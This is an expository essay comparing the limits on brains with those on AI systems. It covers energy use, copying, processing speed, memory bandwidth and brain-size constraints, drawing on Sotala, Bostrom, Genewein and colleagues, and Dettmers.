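# Whether AI systems escape the limits that bind living organisms

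## What counts as a limit, and what is being compared

Every living organism has to eat, has one lifetime to learn in, and loses most of what it learned when it dies. People often say that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are free of these limits. They learn from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, they run on as much electricity as their owners can buy, and a trained system is a file that a computer can duplicate exactly. Some add that AI systems will go on to redesign themselves. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) argues that no company can clone its best engineer, but a company staffed by AI could run a million copies of one, skills and judgment included, and would be limited only by computing power. Patel was 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

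Forecasts of how far and how fast AI can go often depend on whether AI systems escape the limits on living organisms. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report largely from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that AI will level off near human ability, partly because software can be sped up and copied and brains cannot. They multiply three yearly trends, which are a 1.5-fold increase in calculation per dollar, a 2.5-fold increase in spending on hardware and a threefold increase in the efficiency of algorithms. Together these give roughly tenfold growth a year, or ten-billion-fold in a decade if the trends hold. That could be enough to run about ten billion copies of a system for every copy running today, which is more than the number of people alive.

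In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers starts from physical limits and predicts that training ever larger models will become physically infeasible after one or perhaps two more years. Progress in the year since has not looked much like a plateau. Genewein and colleagues list among that year's results an AI-constructed proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Still, a forecaster who misjudges the limits will get the date wrong, so we need to define a limit carefully.

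### Brains and models

An organism is limited by its metabolism, the chemistry that turns food into energy and tissue. A brain uses its share for neurons, cells that pass signals to one another, and learning changes the strength of the connections between them. The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in a human brain comes from four men's brains that one laboratory analysed in 2009. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) reworked the statistics, compared them with data on five women's brains from a second laboratory, and found that the data can only place the average between 61 and 99 billion.

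The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than most light bulbs used to draw. Published estimates range from 12 watts, in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), to 25, in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. The energy a brain needs from food rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011) estimates that a macaque's cerebral cortex, with 1.7 billion neurons, uses 26 kilocalories a day, and a human's, with 16 billion, uses 249.

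A person also has less than a million hours to learn, and cannot transfer the contents of one brain directly to another. People talk, teach and write instead, which is slow and loses a good deal of information. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Griffiths (2020) sorts these constraints into limits on time, computation and communication.

The AI systems in this comparison are mostly neural networks, programs that consist of a very long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A language model trains on text split into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The network predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats across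 an enormous amount of text. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question, and it ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged.

Training and inference both need chips, which are pieces of silicon with billions of tiny switches called transistors. Companies install thousands of chips in data centres, buildings that supply power and remove heat. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, and engineers often count it in individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run many copies of it at once. Each copy, or instance, starts with everything the model learned in training.

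### Three questions to put to a limit

People use the word "limit" for the speed of light, the size of a skull and a late delivery of chips. Three questions help separate these cases.

Some limits on living organisms plainly have a counterpart in machines. The neuroscientist Laughlin (2013) points out in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation* that, except in quantum computers, computing gives off energy, so "energy supply and heat loss ultimately limit processing power". This applies to both neurons and transistors. But a person's inability to pass a whole memory to someone else has no counterpart in networks, because one copy of a network can pass it to another.

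Limits differ in what sets them, who can change them, and what changing them requires. Griffiths contrasts machines, whose training data depends mostly on someone's budget, with people, who can learn only from what one lifetime provides. Biological limits also change, but more slowly. According to *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, apes that eat raw food don't have enough feeding hours in the day to support both a large body and a large brain, and *Homo erectus* probably overcame this limit by cooking. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) disputes the role of cooking. On either account, the change took evolutionary time, and no individual could have chosen to make it.

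A limit is binding if it holds a system back now, so that relaxing it would raise what the system can do. Many real limits are not binding. A well-fed adult who starts eating twice as much does not think any better, so food does not bind that person's brain, even if it once bound the species. Similarly, the Landauer limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature, but present chips use far more than that, and engineers run into other problems first. Genewein and colleagues include the Landauer limit in a list of things no superintelligence could get around, but concede that the list hardly helps to predict whether such a system could, say, cure ageing. The limits that bind now are more mundane. In a July 2026 interview, summarised for Chinese readers by 茄子 (2026) in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman named transistors as the company's largest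 physical bottleneck and electricity as the second largest.

Two systems differ in degree rather than in kind when both face the same limit at different values. For example, signals take time to cross both brains and chips, although electrical signals in a chip move much faster than nerve impulses. Dettmers notes that a chip's larger memory stores are slower than its small ones, even though the technology is the same, because the data has further to travel.

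Two systems differ in kind when a limit on one has no counterpart in the other, or when one can relax the limit by means the other lacks. For example, a copy of a chess program plays as well as the original as soon as it starts, while a grandmaster's identical twin has to learn the game.

Energy is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether a data centre is compared with a single brain or with an organisation. Brains and data centres both stop without energy, but a data centre's operator can contract for another hundred megawatts, while nobody can run a brain at 40 watts. By the second half of the definition, that is a difference in kind. However, data centres grow mostly by adding chips, not by forcing more current through each one, and a firm does much the same when it hires people. If the comparison is with a firm, the remaining difference is one of degree, in the price and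 speed of expansion.

### One brain, one copy, or everyone

The choice of what to count on each side can therefore decide the comparison before anyone looks at the evidence. For example, an interviewer in India asked Altman about AI's electricity use in February 2026. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his reply that training a human also takes a lot of energy. He counted twenty years of life and all the food eaten in that time, then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. In his view, the fair test is to compare the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a person uses to answer one, and by that measure AI has "probably" caught up.

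Altman's answer combines three comparisons, based on one act of thought, one upbringing and one species, and they give different results. His figure for a ChatGPT query, 0.34 watt-hours, would run a 20-watt brain for about a minute, so on the narrowest comparison ChatGPT uses less energy if the person needs longer than that to answer. The figure dates from June 2025, before later models, and queries vary a great deal. The widest comparison is harder to make because the 100 billion people it counts also produced the writing that models train on, so if their energy use is included in the human total, it should be included in the machine's too.

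Comparing one brain with one running copy of a model leaves out the machine's most striking advantage, which comes from running many copies. But the machine looks absurdly wasteful if one brain is compared with a whole installation. The supercomputer Frontier draws 21 megawatts, according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, which is as much as a million brains. An AI data centre of that size could serve a great many users at once, so its total power use does not show how much energy goes into each person's work.

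It is hard to say what counts as one AI system. Patel expects the boundaries between instances to blur, as a central model sends out specialised copies and takes back what they have learned. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances, so they require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years.

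The human side of the comparison is not fixed either. Griffiths observes that people get around the limits of one life and one brain through teaching, writing, the division of labour and institutions such as scientific journals. A physicist with a library can do more than a physicist without one. Genewein and colleagues point out that if every tool counts as human ability, people could match any superintelligence by building one and using it. They therefore allow their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. This cut-off is arbitrary, but some cut-off is necessary because a scientist who works with an AI system today could be counted on either side.

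Counting AI systems or people isn't enough to compare their limits either. In a conversation on the economics of AI published by the research group Epoch AI, the speakers note that a trillion copies of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could not have sped up AI research without limit, with or without human colleagues. They add that human engineers, however many a firm hires, can only get so much done in five minutes.

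Measuring brains and computers in a common unit such as FLOP does not make the comparison sound. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* reports estimates of the brain's raw processing power between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives at least 10^17 by one definition and warns against taking the analogy with digital computers literally. The highest of these figures is at least ten thousand times the lowest.

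The best-known attempt to forecast AI from biology ran into all these difficulties. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when the industry would have that much. She took a weighted average of several estimates based on biology. Some started from a single human brain. The largest covered every calculation in every animal brain in evolutionary history and came to 10^45 FLOP, compared with about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3. Her forecast was the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late.

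Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) traces the forecast's error to the rate of change rather than the odd choice of units. The extreme yardsticks roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain doing tasks of hours to days, barely moves the date. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was nearer 200%. As a result, effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. With the measured rates, a later version of the model gives 2030. The choice of unit can decide the answer, but in this case how fast people could move the limit mattered more.

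The literature divides into three positions. Patel and others hold that machines escape biological limits, because their owners can copy, enlarge and speed up a trained model in ways that no organism can match. Dettmers holds that computing is as physical as metabolism, so AI systems meet limits of energy, matter and distance just as animals do. The third position is that limits are part of what makes organisms intelligent. Griffiths argues that they gave human thought its particular shape. Feng and Du (2026) make a stronger claim in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, that the brain's powers arise "not despite but because of" its flaws.

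## The case that machines escape biological limits

In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave two talks on BBC radio about machines that might think. In one, he assumed for the sake of argument that such machines were possible and expected them to outdo people before long. He mentioned two advantages they would have, that "there would be no question of the machines dying" and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. In the other talk, he said that pigs or rats might also overtake humanity one day, but that nobody worries about this because evolution would take millions of years. He thought that if machines ever overtook humanity, they would almost certainly do so within a thousand years.

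Turing was being provocative. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) reads the talks as satire on intellectuals who wanted to keep their power, but argues that Turing sincerely believed in the machines he described. Turing did not develop his remark about death, but later writers worked out what else a mind might gain by running on a computer.

### Sotala's and Bostrom's lists

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, first argues that the owner of a digital mind can move it to better hardware, while people can't do much to upgrade a brain. Even a mind that runs only 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month of thinking time every year.

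Adding processors does not always increase speed, however. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, by which a program runs 1/((1−f) + f/n) times faster on n processors if a fraction f of its work can run in parallel. If 95% of the work can run in parallel, a thousand processors make the program about 20 times faster, and a million barely improve on that because the remaining 5% must still run in sequence. People often use extra processors to solve larger problems rather than to solve the same problem sooner. Sotala suggests that a digital mind could similarly use them to follow more trains of thought at once.

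The next group of advantages comes from self-improvement. A mind with access to its own code could try out changes on thousands of copies of itself and delete the copies that got worse. It could adopt faster algorithms, which sometimes matter more than faster chips. Computers solved one production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with hardware accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000. A digital mind could also acquire new faculties, such as a sense for computer code that would recognise two differently written programs as the same procedure, much as human vision recognises a blue object as blue under yellow light. It could also do without boredom and fatigue. If such changes made the mind better at finding further changes, the result would be recursive self-improvement.

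The first co-operative advantage Sotala lists is copying. A child needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, but a copied mind needs only a computer to run on. Large groups of people struggle to work together because each member gains by leaving the effort to others. Copies with the same goals and no self-interest would not have this problem. They might also misunderstand one another less, and a copy that had mastered a skill could pass it to the rest. People also have handicaps that a machine might lack, such as overconfidence and a habit of answering an easier question than the one asked.

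Sotala considers the objection that companies and governments are already more powerful than any individual, so AI would only add more of the same. He answers that an organisation can do more things at once by adding people, but it can't make them think faster or give them new faculties, and it tends to become less efficient as it grows. On his account, then, several of a machine's advantages are differences in kind even when it is compared with an organisation.

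Nearly all of these advantages depend on minds that are easy to understand and modify. Current neural networks only partly meet that condition. Their developers can change any weight by hand, but they usually can't tell which ones to change, so they rely on further training.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints it. By his figures, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary chip runs at about two billion cycles a second. Anything a brain does in under a second can therefore involve no more than about a hundred steps in a row, so the brain has to compensate by doing many things at once. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can communicate by light, which travels at 300 million metres a second. For a signal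 to cross a system and return within ten milliseconds, a brain can be only about 60 centimetres wide, but a computer could be as big as a dwarf planet.

The remaining hardware advantages on the list are size, memory and durability. Skull size and food supply limit how many neurons a brain can have, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Human working memory holds four or five items. By one estimate, an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, less than a cheap phone stores. Neurons are less reliable than transistors, and brains tire after a few hours and decay after a few decades.

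Bostrom lists five advantages of software over brains. Programmers can alter software more easily than surgeons can alter a brain. They can also copy it exactly, and the copies can share one purpose. The copies can share memories too. If they stored these in a common format, a billion copies could synchronise every hour, so that each had what all the others had just learned. Finally, designers could add specialised faculties for engineering or business, comparable to the ones people have for sight and language.

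Some entries describe limits that people don't reach. Bostrom himself doubts that anyone fills their long-term memory in a lifetime, because people take in information so slowly. If so, a larger memory would not help a person much unless they could also take in information faster. The human skull is well within the 60-centimetre bound, so something else must limit brain size first. Bostrom also conceded in 2014 that the brain's computing power still compared well with that of digital computers.

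### Six advantages that grow with compute

Sotala and Bostrom were describing minds that did not exist, whereas Genewein and colleagues could point to working language models and list fewer advantages, six in all. They derive these six from the fact that people have an AI system's complete code. Any sufficiently powerful digital computer can run that code at whatever speed the hardware allows, pause it for any length of time and restart it. Their central claim is that all six advantages grow as computers improve, "in ways that biological intelligence cannot be scaled".

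The first argument is about the speed of input and output. Language models can already take in several books in seconds, and a machine with suitable sensors and motors could also exchange information with the physical world quickly.

More compute can also speed up internal processing, letting a system take more steps in a row in the same time or explore more possibilities at once. But Genewein and colleagues say that the performance of today's models levels off fairly soon as they are given more compute for a single problem.

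Memory is another advantage. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, the highest-ranked models accept a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words. That doesn't mean they can reason well about all of that text together, and Genewein and colleagues list very long inputs among the things today's models still handle badly. Models also memorise large parts of the internet during training, and Genewein and colleagues think they are far from the limit of what they can memorise.

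The fourth advantage is substrate independence. A program isn't tied to one machine the way a person is tied to one aging brain. An operator can move an AI system to a faster or more economical computer, perhaps while it is running, or spread its parts over several kinds of hardware.

Operators can also copy an AI system without loss, duplicating both its code, which the paper compares to DNA, and its memory, which it compares to a lifetime's experience. They can therefore keep backups, start copies when they need them and halt them afterwards. They could suspend a system for a long space flight, which would be much harder to do with an astronaut.

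Finally, AI systems can share what they experience. One system can store everything it saw and did, and others can train on the recording. Identical copies can also exchange the changes that training makes to their weights, which is the advantage that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, stresses most. Genewein and colleagues caution that a recording may leave out what the system knew when it acted, so a learner can draw the wrong lesson from its actions alone.

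Not all six abilities grow with compute. Copies are exact however many chips their owner has, and a program either can or can't move to another machine. But more compute lets an owner make more use of these abilities, because there are more machines to move to and room for more copies. A human population can also grow, but each new brain is about the same size as the last and starts with none of its parents' knowledge. People benefit from better computers, since they can collect and process more data. Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to benefit far more, because they run on the improving hardware themselves.

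Falling costs make this claim less dependent on ever-larger budgets. By one estimate, better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold every year, even with no growth in spending. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. Actual prices for a given level of performance have fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year depending on the estimate, though competition between sellers explains part of that. The amount of food a brain needs, by contrast, has barely changed since Turing gave his talks.

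### The argument and its critics

Put together, the lists support an argument with three premises:

1. A brain has a size, a speed and a lifespan that its owner can hardly change.
2. The owners of an AI system can enlarge it, speed it up, pause it, copy it and move it to better hardware.
3. These changes make the system, or a group of its copies, more capable.

Nothing therefore keeps machines near the human level. Evolution happened to bring humans to that level within the limits of their skull size, food supply and lifespan, none of which apply to a data centre.

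The premise that more hardware brings more ability often goes unstated, and it needs the most defence. Genewein and colleagues concede that only giving a search program more compute fails in almost every realistic task, including chess, where strong programs also need a good way to choose which moves to examine. But they argue that even if every individual AI system stopped improving at about the level of an average person, growth in compute would still allow millions of copies to run, perhaps each much faster than a person, and these could divide up work as companies and research institutes do. Their prediction that AI will probably not level off near human ability therefore applies only to groups of AI systems.

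Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this fallback. Human groups succeed partly because many people can work at once and partly because the members know different things. Copies of one model can also work at once, but they may all know the same things and miss the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how far such a group can outperform its members, even when each copy has different instructions.

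Few people dispute that a brain's size, speed and lifespan are fixed. Griffiths points out that people get round these limits with writing, teaching and institutions. This weakens the contrast between brains and machines, because a machine then has to outdo a whole civilisation. Dettmers disputes the premise that owners can keep making their machines larger and faster, since each enlargement needs energy and materials, and data has to move over some distance. Disputes about the supply of training data and about recursive self-improvement concern the same premise. A larger network needs more data to learn from. If AI systems can improve their own design, owners will be able to make them larger and faster sooner, but not if research gets harder faster than the systems improve.

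Other critics accept that machines can grow but deny that growth brings the ability that matters. Feng and Du hold that limits helped to make organisms intelligent. If so, a system without those limits may lack something that no amount of hardware can provide. People who stress bodies and experiments object that a machine that thinks a thousand times faster would still have to wait for a chemical reaction to finish. Nobody doubts that a file can be duplicated exactly, but people disagree about how much the copies can learn from one another.

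Even if every premise holds, the argument does not show how far machines would surpass the human level. Genewein and colleagues expect diminishing returns or a hard limit on compute to determine that, and they accept that physics, including the speed of light, limits any superintelligence.

### How much faster is a machine?

Speed is the easiest of these advantages to test, and Bostrom's figures appear to show that machines have a decisive lead. A processor runs at two billion cycles a second, ten million times the rate of a neuron that fires 200 times a second. A machine that thought ten million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in about three seconds.

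No existing system comes close to that. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second. A person who speaks at 150 words a minute produces 2.5 words a second, so the model is 30 times faster. The speeds that Artificial Analysis measured for current models give similar results:

| Model and setting | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech at 150 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
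| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 28 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 428 | 128 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 474 |

The fastest models are not the most capable. Nemotron scores 14 on the site's intelligence index, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, and Celeris-1 has no score.

A chip's clock runs ten million times as fast as a neuron can fire, but the chip writes only about 30 times as fast as a person speaks because it takes far more steps for each token. A person takes 0.3 seconds to say one token, and in that time a neuron can fire at most 60 times. A chip that runs at two billion cycles a second and writes 100 tokens a second takes 20 million cycles per token, about 333,000 times as many steps. Ten million divided by 333,000 is about 30.

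The chip needs so many cycles because a large model has billions of weights and the chip has far fewer circuits for multiplying. Those circuits process the weights one batch at a time, and each batch first has to arrive from memory. In a brain, billions of neurons work at the same time, and the connections that store what the brain has learned also carry its signals. So most of the chip's advantage in raw speed only makes up for having fewer parts working at once. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or between chips, can take up most of the time.

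Amdahl's law limits how much extra chips can speed up a language model's writing, because the model usually produces its tokens in order, each depending on those before it. Extra chips help more with reading, because all the words of a book are available from the start and many can be processed together. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours for a book of 100,000 words. A model that processes the book in ten seconds is 2,400 times faster.

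Speech may also be the wrong yardstick, since people can think without talking. Models also do a lot of work before they answer. At the settings in the table, Gemini 4 Carbon took about two and a half minutes to begin its answer, and Claude Opus 5.5 took more than ten. The time a model needs to finish a task is a more useful measure. Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic*, a page on the Claude developer's models, gives average times for the tasks in the site's intelligence index. Claude Fable 5.2 takes 5.5 minutes per task at its lowest setting and scores 54, while at its highest it takes 41.8 minutes and scores 65. Much of the model's speed is therefore used to improve its answers rather than to finish sooner.

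Two further figures support the claim that owners can speed up machines. The previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, scored at most 50 and needed 19.2 minutes per task to do so, so the new version gets better results in less than a third of the time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers who pay double can also have the model run up to 2.5 times faster, whereas an employer cannot get the same speedup by doubling a mathematician's pay.

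A factor of 30 is still large. In twelve days, a model writes as many words as a person would produce in a year of talking without sleep, and the model doesn't tire. The speed argument still holds, but the ratio is in the tens for writing and in the thousands for reading, so expectations based on a ratio of ten million are far too high.

### What the DeepMind authors concede

Genewein and colleagues also name some disadvantages of digital machines, including their energy use. A digital chip represents everything as ones and zeros and uses power to keep the two distinct. An analogue device computes directly with physical quantities, for example by joining two wires so that their currents add up. In principle this could take less energy. But keeping ones and zeros distinct also makes exact copies possible, so a designer who gave it up to save power might lose one of the main advantages of digital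 machines.

Light, sound and pressure vary continuously, so a digital machine must also convert them into numbers before it can use them, and convert numbers back into movement when it acts.

A third concession concerns the speed of input and output, the first item on their list. They cite the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who compares how much information a system can process with how fast it can exchange it. People process a lot but communicate slowly. Lawrence argues that this forces them to form deep models of the world and of each other, because a few words have to convey a lot. A machine that can transmit everything has less need to summarise, so it may never learn such abstractions, or may form very different ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human concepts, at least to some degree. They leave open whether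 that is enough.

Their doubt comes from a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, that systems trained mainly on human writing may be confined to the concepts people have already formed. The report calls this the abstraction barrier and illustrates it with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. The authors think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

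Recent results don't settle the question. The same report mentions AI systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices and produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up calculation. These discoveries are new, but mathematicians had already formulated the problems and most of the concepts needed to state them. If the barrier is real, it could keep any single AI system near the human level, though Genewein and colleagues think large groups of copies might still exceed that level.

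## The case that computing is bound by physics as metabolism is

Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to run language models on less hardware, denies that owners can keep making their machines larger and faster. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* is about artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do everything people do, including physical work. Dettmers complains that people who forecast it treat computing as an abstract idea, when every calculation happens in some place and the data has to get there first.

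He starts from the claim that moving data takes more resources than calculating with it, and that the gap widens as transistors shrink. Each equal gain also takes several times the resources of the last. Better chips used to supply those resources at little extra cost, but by his account chips stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, and the workarounds used since then are nearly exhausted. Developers therefore need exponentially growing budgets to keep making the same gains, which is why in December 2025 he gave scaling one or perhaps two more years. He also holds that human brains have already reached the corresponding limit.

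### Why arithmetic is cheap and data is expensive

A processor can only calculate with numbers that have reached its arithmetic circuits. Chips keep a little memory right beside those circuits and more of it further away. A flat memory that holds four times as much data is about twice as wide, so the average item travels twice as far. Dettmers treats the resources needed for a calculation as nearly constant and those needed to move data as growing with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors help calculation more than they help data movement, so designers have given memory an ever larger share of the chip. He thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs ten billion billion operations a second, but could not supply it with data fast enough to use that speed.

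Nvidia's B200, a chip that many AI data centres use, can process numbers much faster than its main memory can supply them. It can perform about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which take up one byte each. The memory, in stacks beside the processor, delivers about 8 trillion bytes a second. The chip could therefore do about 560 operations for each number that arrives.

When a chip generates text for one user, each token takes only two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. But as *A3C3* (2026) explains, the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token. If a model has 100 billion one-byte weights, reading them takes 12.5 milliseconds, which limits the chip to 80 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes only 0.04 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

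Operators recover much of this capacity by serving many users together, because the chip can then read the weights once for the whole batch of conversations. In this example, about 280 conversations would keep the circuits fully busy. Dettmers points out that a company therefore needs a large user base to run a large model efficiently. But the chip must also store and read separate intermediate results for each conversation, and these grow with the length of the text.

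*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion about text generation, that memory bandwidth (the rate at which memory delivers data) sets the speed, rather than the peak rate of arithmetic. The largest models also don't fit in any single chip's memory, so engineers have to spread them over many chips and connect these with fast links. The links get slower with distance. These are approximate figures for a B200:

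| Where the data comes from | Bytes per second | Time to move 100 billion bytes |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own main memory | 8 trillion | 0.0125 seconds |
| A neighbouring chip, over a direct link | 0.9 trillion | 0.11 seconds |
| Another part of the data centre, through one network card | 0.05 trillion | 2 seconds |

Engineers can get round some of this. Many recent models divide part of their weights into tens or hundreds of groups and use only a few for each token, so the chip has less to read. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) warns that such models need more memory in total and more communication between chips. Its proposals include a form of flash memory with ten times the capacity of today's memory stacks at a similar speed, and memory mounted directly on top of the processor. Mounting memory there would make a chip slightly more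 like a brain, which doesn't keep memory and calculation apart. Spreading a model over more chips also helps, but *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on text generation, lists the time chips spend synchronising among the main bottlenecks.

Dettmers does not expect better software designs to help much, because he considers the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, close to the physical optimum. It combines efficient local calculation with a simple way to gather information from further away.

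### Food, wiring and the size of brains

Dettmers believes that food constrains animals in the same way. He writes that anyone who knows a primate's average food intake can calculate its number of neurons "within 99% accuracy". Cooking let people sustain larger brains, but a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and her gut could not supply both if they were bigger. He concludes that human intelligence has reached its limit.

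The research on food and neurons supports a narrower claim, that feeding time limits the size of body and brain a primate can sustain. In *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimate that a primate weighing M kilograms takes in 25.4 × M^0.526 kilocalories for every hour it feeds. Its body needs 70 × M^0.75 kilocalories a day, and its brain needs another 6 for every billion neurons. The body's needs rise faster with weight than hourly intake does, so larger apes have to feed for longer. By these estimates, a 125-kilogram gorilla with 33 billion neurons has to feed for 8.8 hours a day, while field studies report about 7.8. A human on the same raw diet would need more than nine hours.

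The formula gives the maximum number of neurons for each combination of body weight and feeding time. It can't convert food intake into a neuron count, because the same food can support either a heavier body or a larger brain. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel also calculated intake from body weight rather than measuring it directly. The direct proportion Herculano-Houzel found earlier was between neurons and the brain's own energy use, not the animal's food intake.

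Alianda Cornélio and colleagues ran a similar model in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* and found the trade-off unlikely. In it, a gorilla that weighed 100 kilograms instead of 110 could support 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion on the same food. They add that the oldest strong evidence of controlled fire dates from about 790,000 years ago, when brains had already been growing for well over a million years.

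Well-fed people today could easily eat enough to support a much larger brain. At 6 kilocalories per billion neurons, a second set of 86 billion would use about 516 kilocalories a day, roughly what a 100-gram bar of chocolate contains.

The idea that mothers reach an energy ceiling in pregnancy comes from a hypothesis that labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply. Its proponents put her limit at about 2.1 times her resting energy use before pregnancy, based on one study of 12 British women. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, pooled 12 studies with 303 women from eight countries. Average energy use exceeded the supposed ceiling in four of the studies, and across all of them it rose steadily towards birth without levelling off. Cordey and colleagues calculate that if labour began only when the fetus's needs crossed that ceiling, a baby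 born at 40 weeks would weigh 4.9 kilograms.

The dispute about birth continues. *An evolutionary genomic perspective*, a review from June 2026, still lists both the mother's metabolism and the size of the pelvis as constraints on the timing of birth. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* defends the older view that the baby has to fit through the birth canal, and reports that a newborn human has at most 30% of its adult brain mass, compared with 40 to 65% in great apes. Most of the human brain's growth therefore comes after birth, so even a firm limit on growth during pregnancy would not determine the size of the adult brain.

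Wiring is a better candidate for the limit on brain size. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that heat and energy supply alone would probably not stop the brain's growth until it was at least ten times its present size, and he also doubts that birth sets the limit. Connections multiply faster than the units they connect. If every unit has a line to every other, 10 units need 90 lines and 100 units need 9,900. Brains avoid this by connecting each unit to only some of the others, but long fibres still take up a larger share of bigger brains. They fill 6% of the cortex in a hedgehog and more than 40% in a human. Signals also take longer to travel along longer fibres.

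Hofman's model predicts that a brain with the human layout would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present size. Beyond that, extra neurons would make the brain less efficient. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, the cortex and its wiring would leave no room for the rest of the brain. These figures are extrapolations, and Hofman allows that evolution might produce new structures, but scans of living primates show the same trend. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate* found that larger brains have relatively fewer long-range connections and that signals take longer paths through them.

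Biology supports Dettmers's argument about data movement much better than his argument about calories. Large brains and large data centres both rely on dense connections between neighbours and sparse ones over long distances, because connecting every part to every other would take too many resources.

### Exponential costs and the price of chips

Dettmers gives two reasons why steady progress should need exponentially growing resources. First, resources take up space, so they interfere with one another more as a project gathers more of them in one place. Second, new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones, which limits how much each new idea can add. He points to particle physics, where billion-dollar experiments have recently ruled out theories without leading to better ones.

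Language models fit the pattern up to a point. Their prediction error falls roughly as a power of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining error. But usefulness need not rise at the same steady rate. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that performance on many tests had improved faster in recent years. Steady progress can also continue for as long as compute grows exponentially.

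According to Dettmers, better chips used to account for most of this growth, so developers could get steady gains from roughly linear budgets. *From AGI to ASI* reports trends that contradict this claim, with budgets growing exponentially over the past decade. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, mostly because spending grew 2.5-fold a year, which compounds to almost 10,000-fold in ten years.

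If a company or an industry spent half a trillion dollars a year and multiplied that by 2.5 every year, its spending would exceed the output of the entire world economy in about six years. Dettmers is right that growth at this pace has to end, but financial limits could end it well before physical ones do.

Dettmers claims that the gains in chips since 2018 have come from features a manufacturer can add only once. He lists arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers together (Nvidia calls them Tensor Cores), fast stacked memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits, and they take less time to move. But 4-bit numbers can't get much shorter, and Dettmers expects further changes to make memory use more efficient only by making calculation less efficient, or the reverse.

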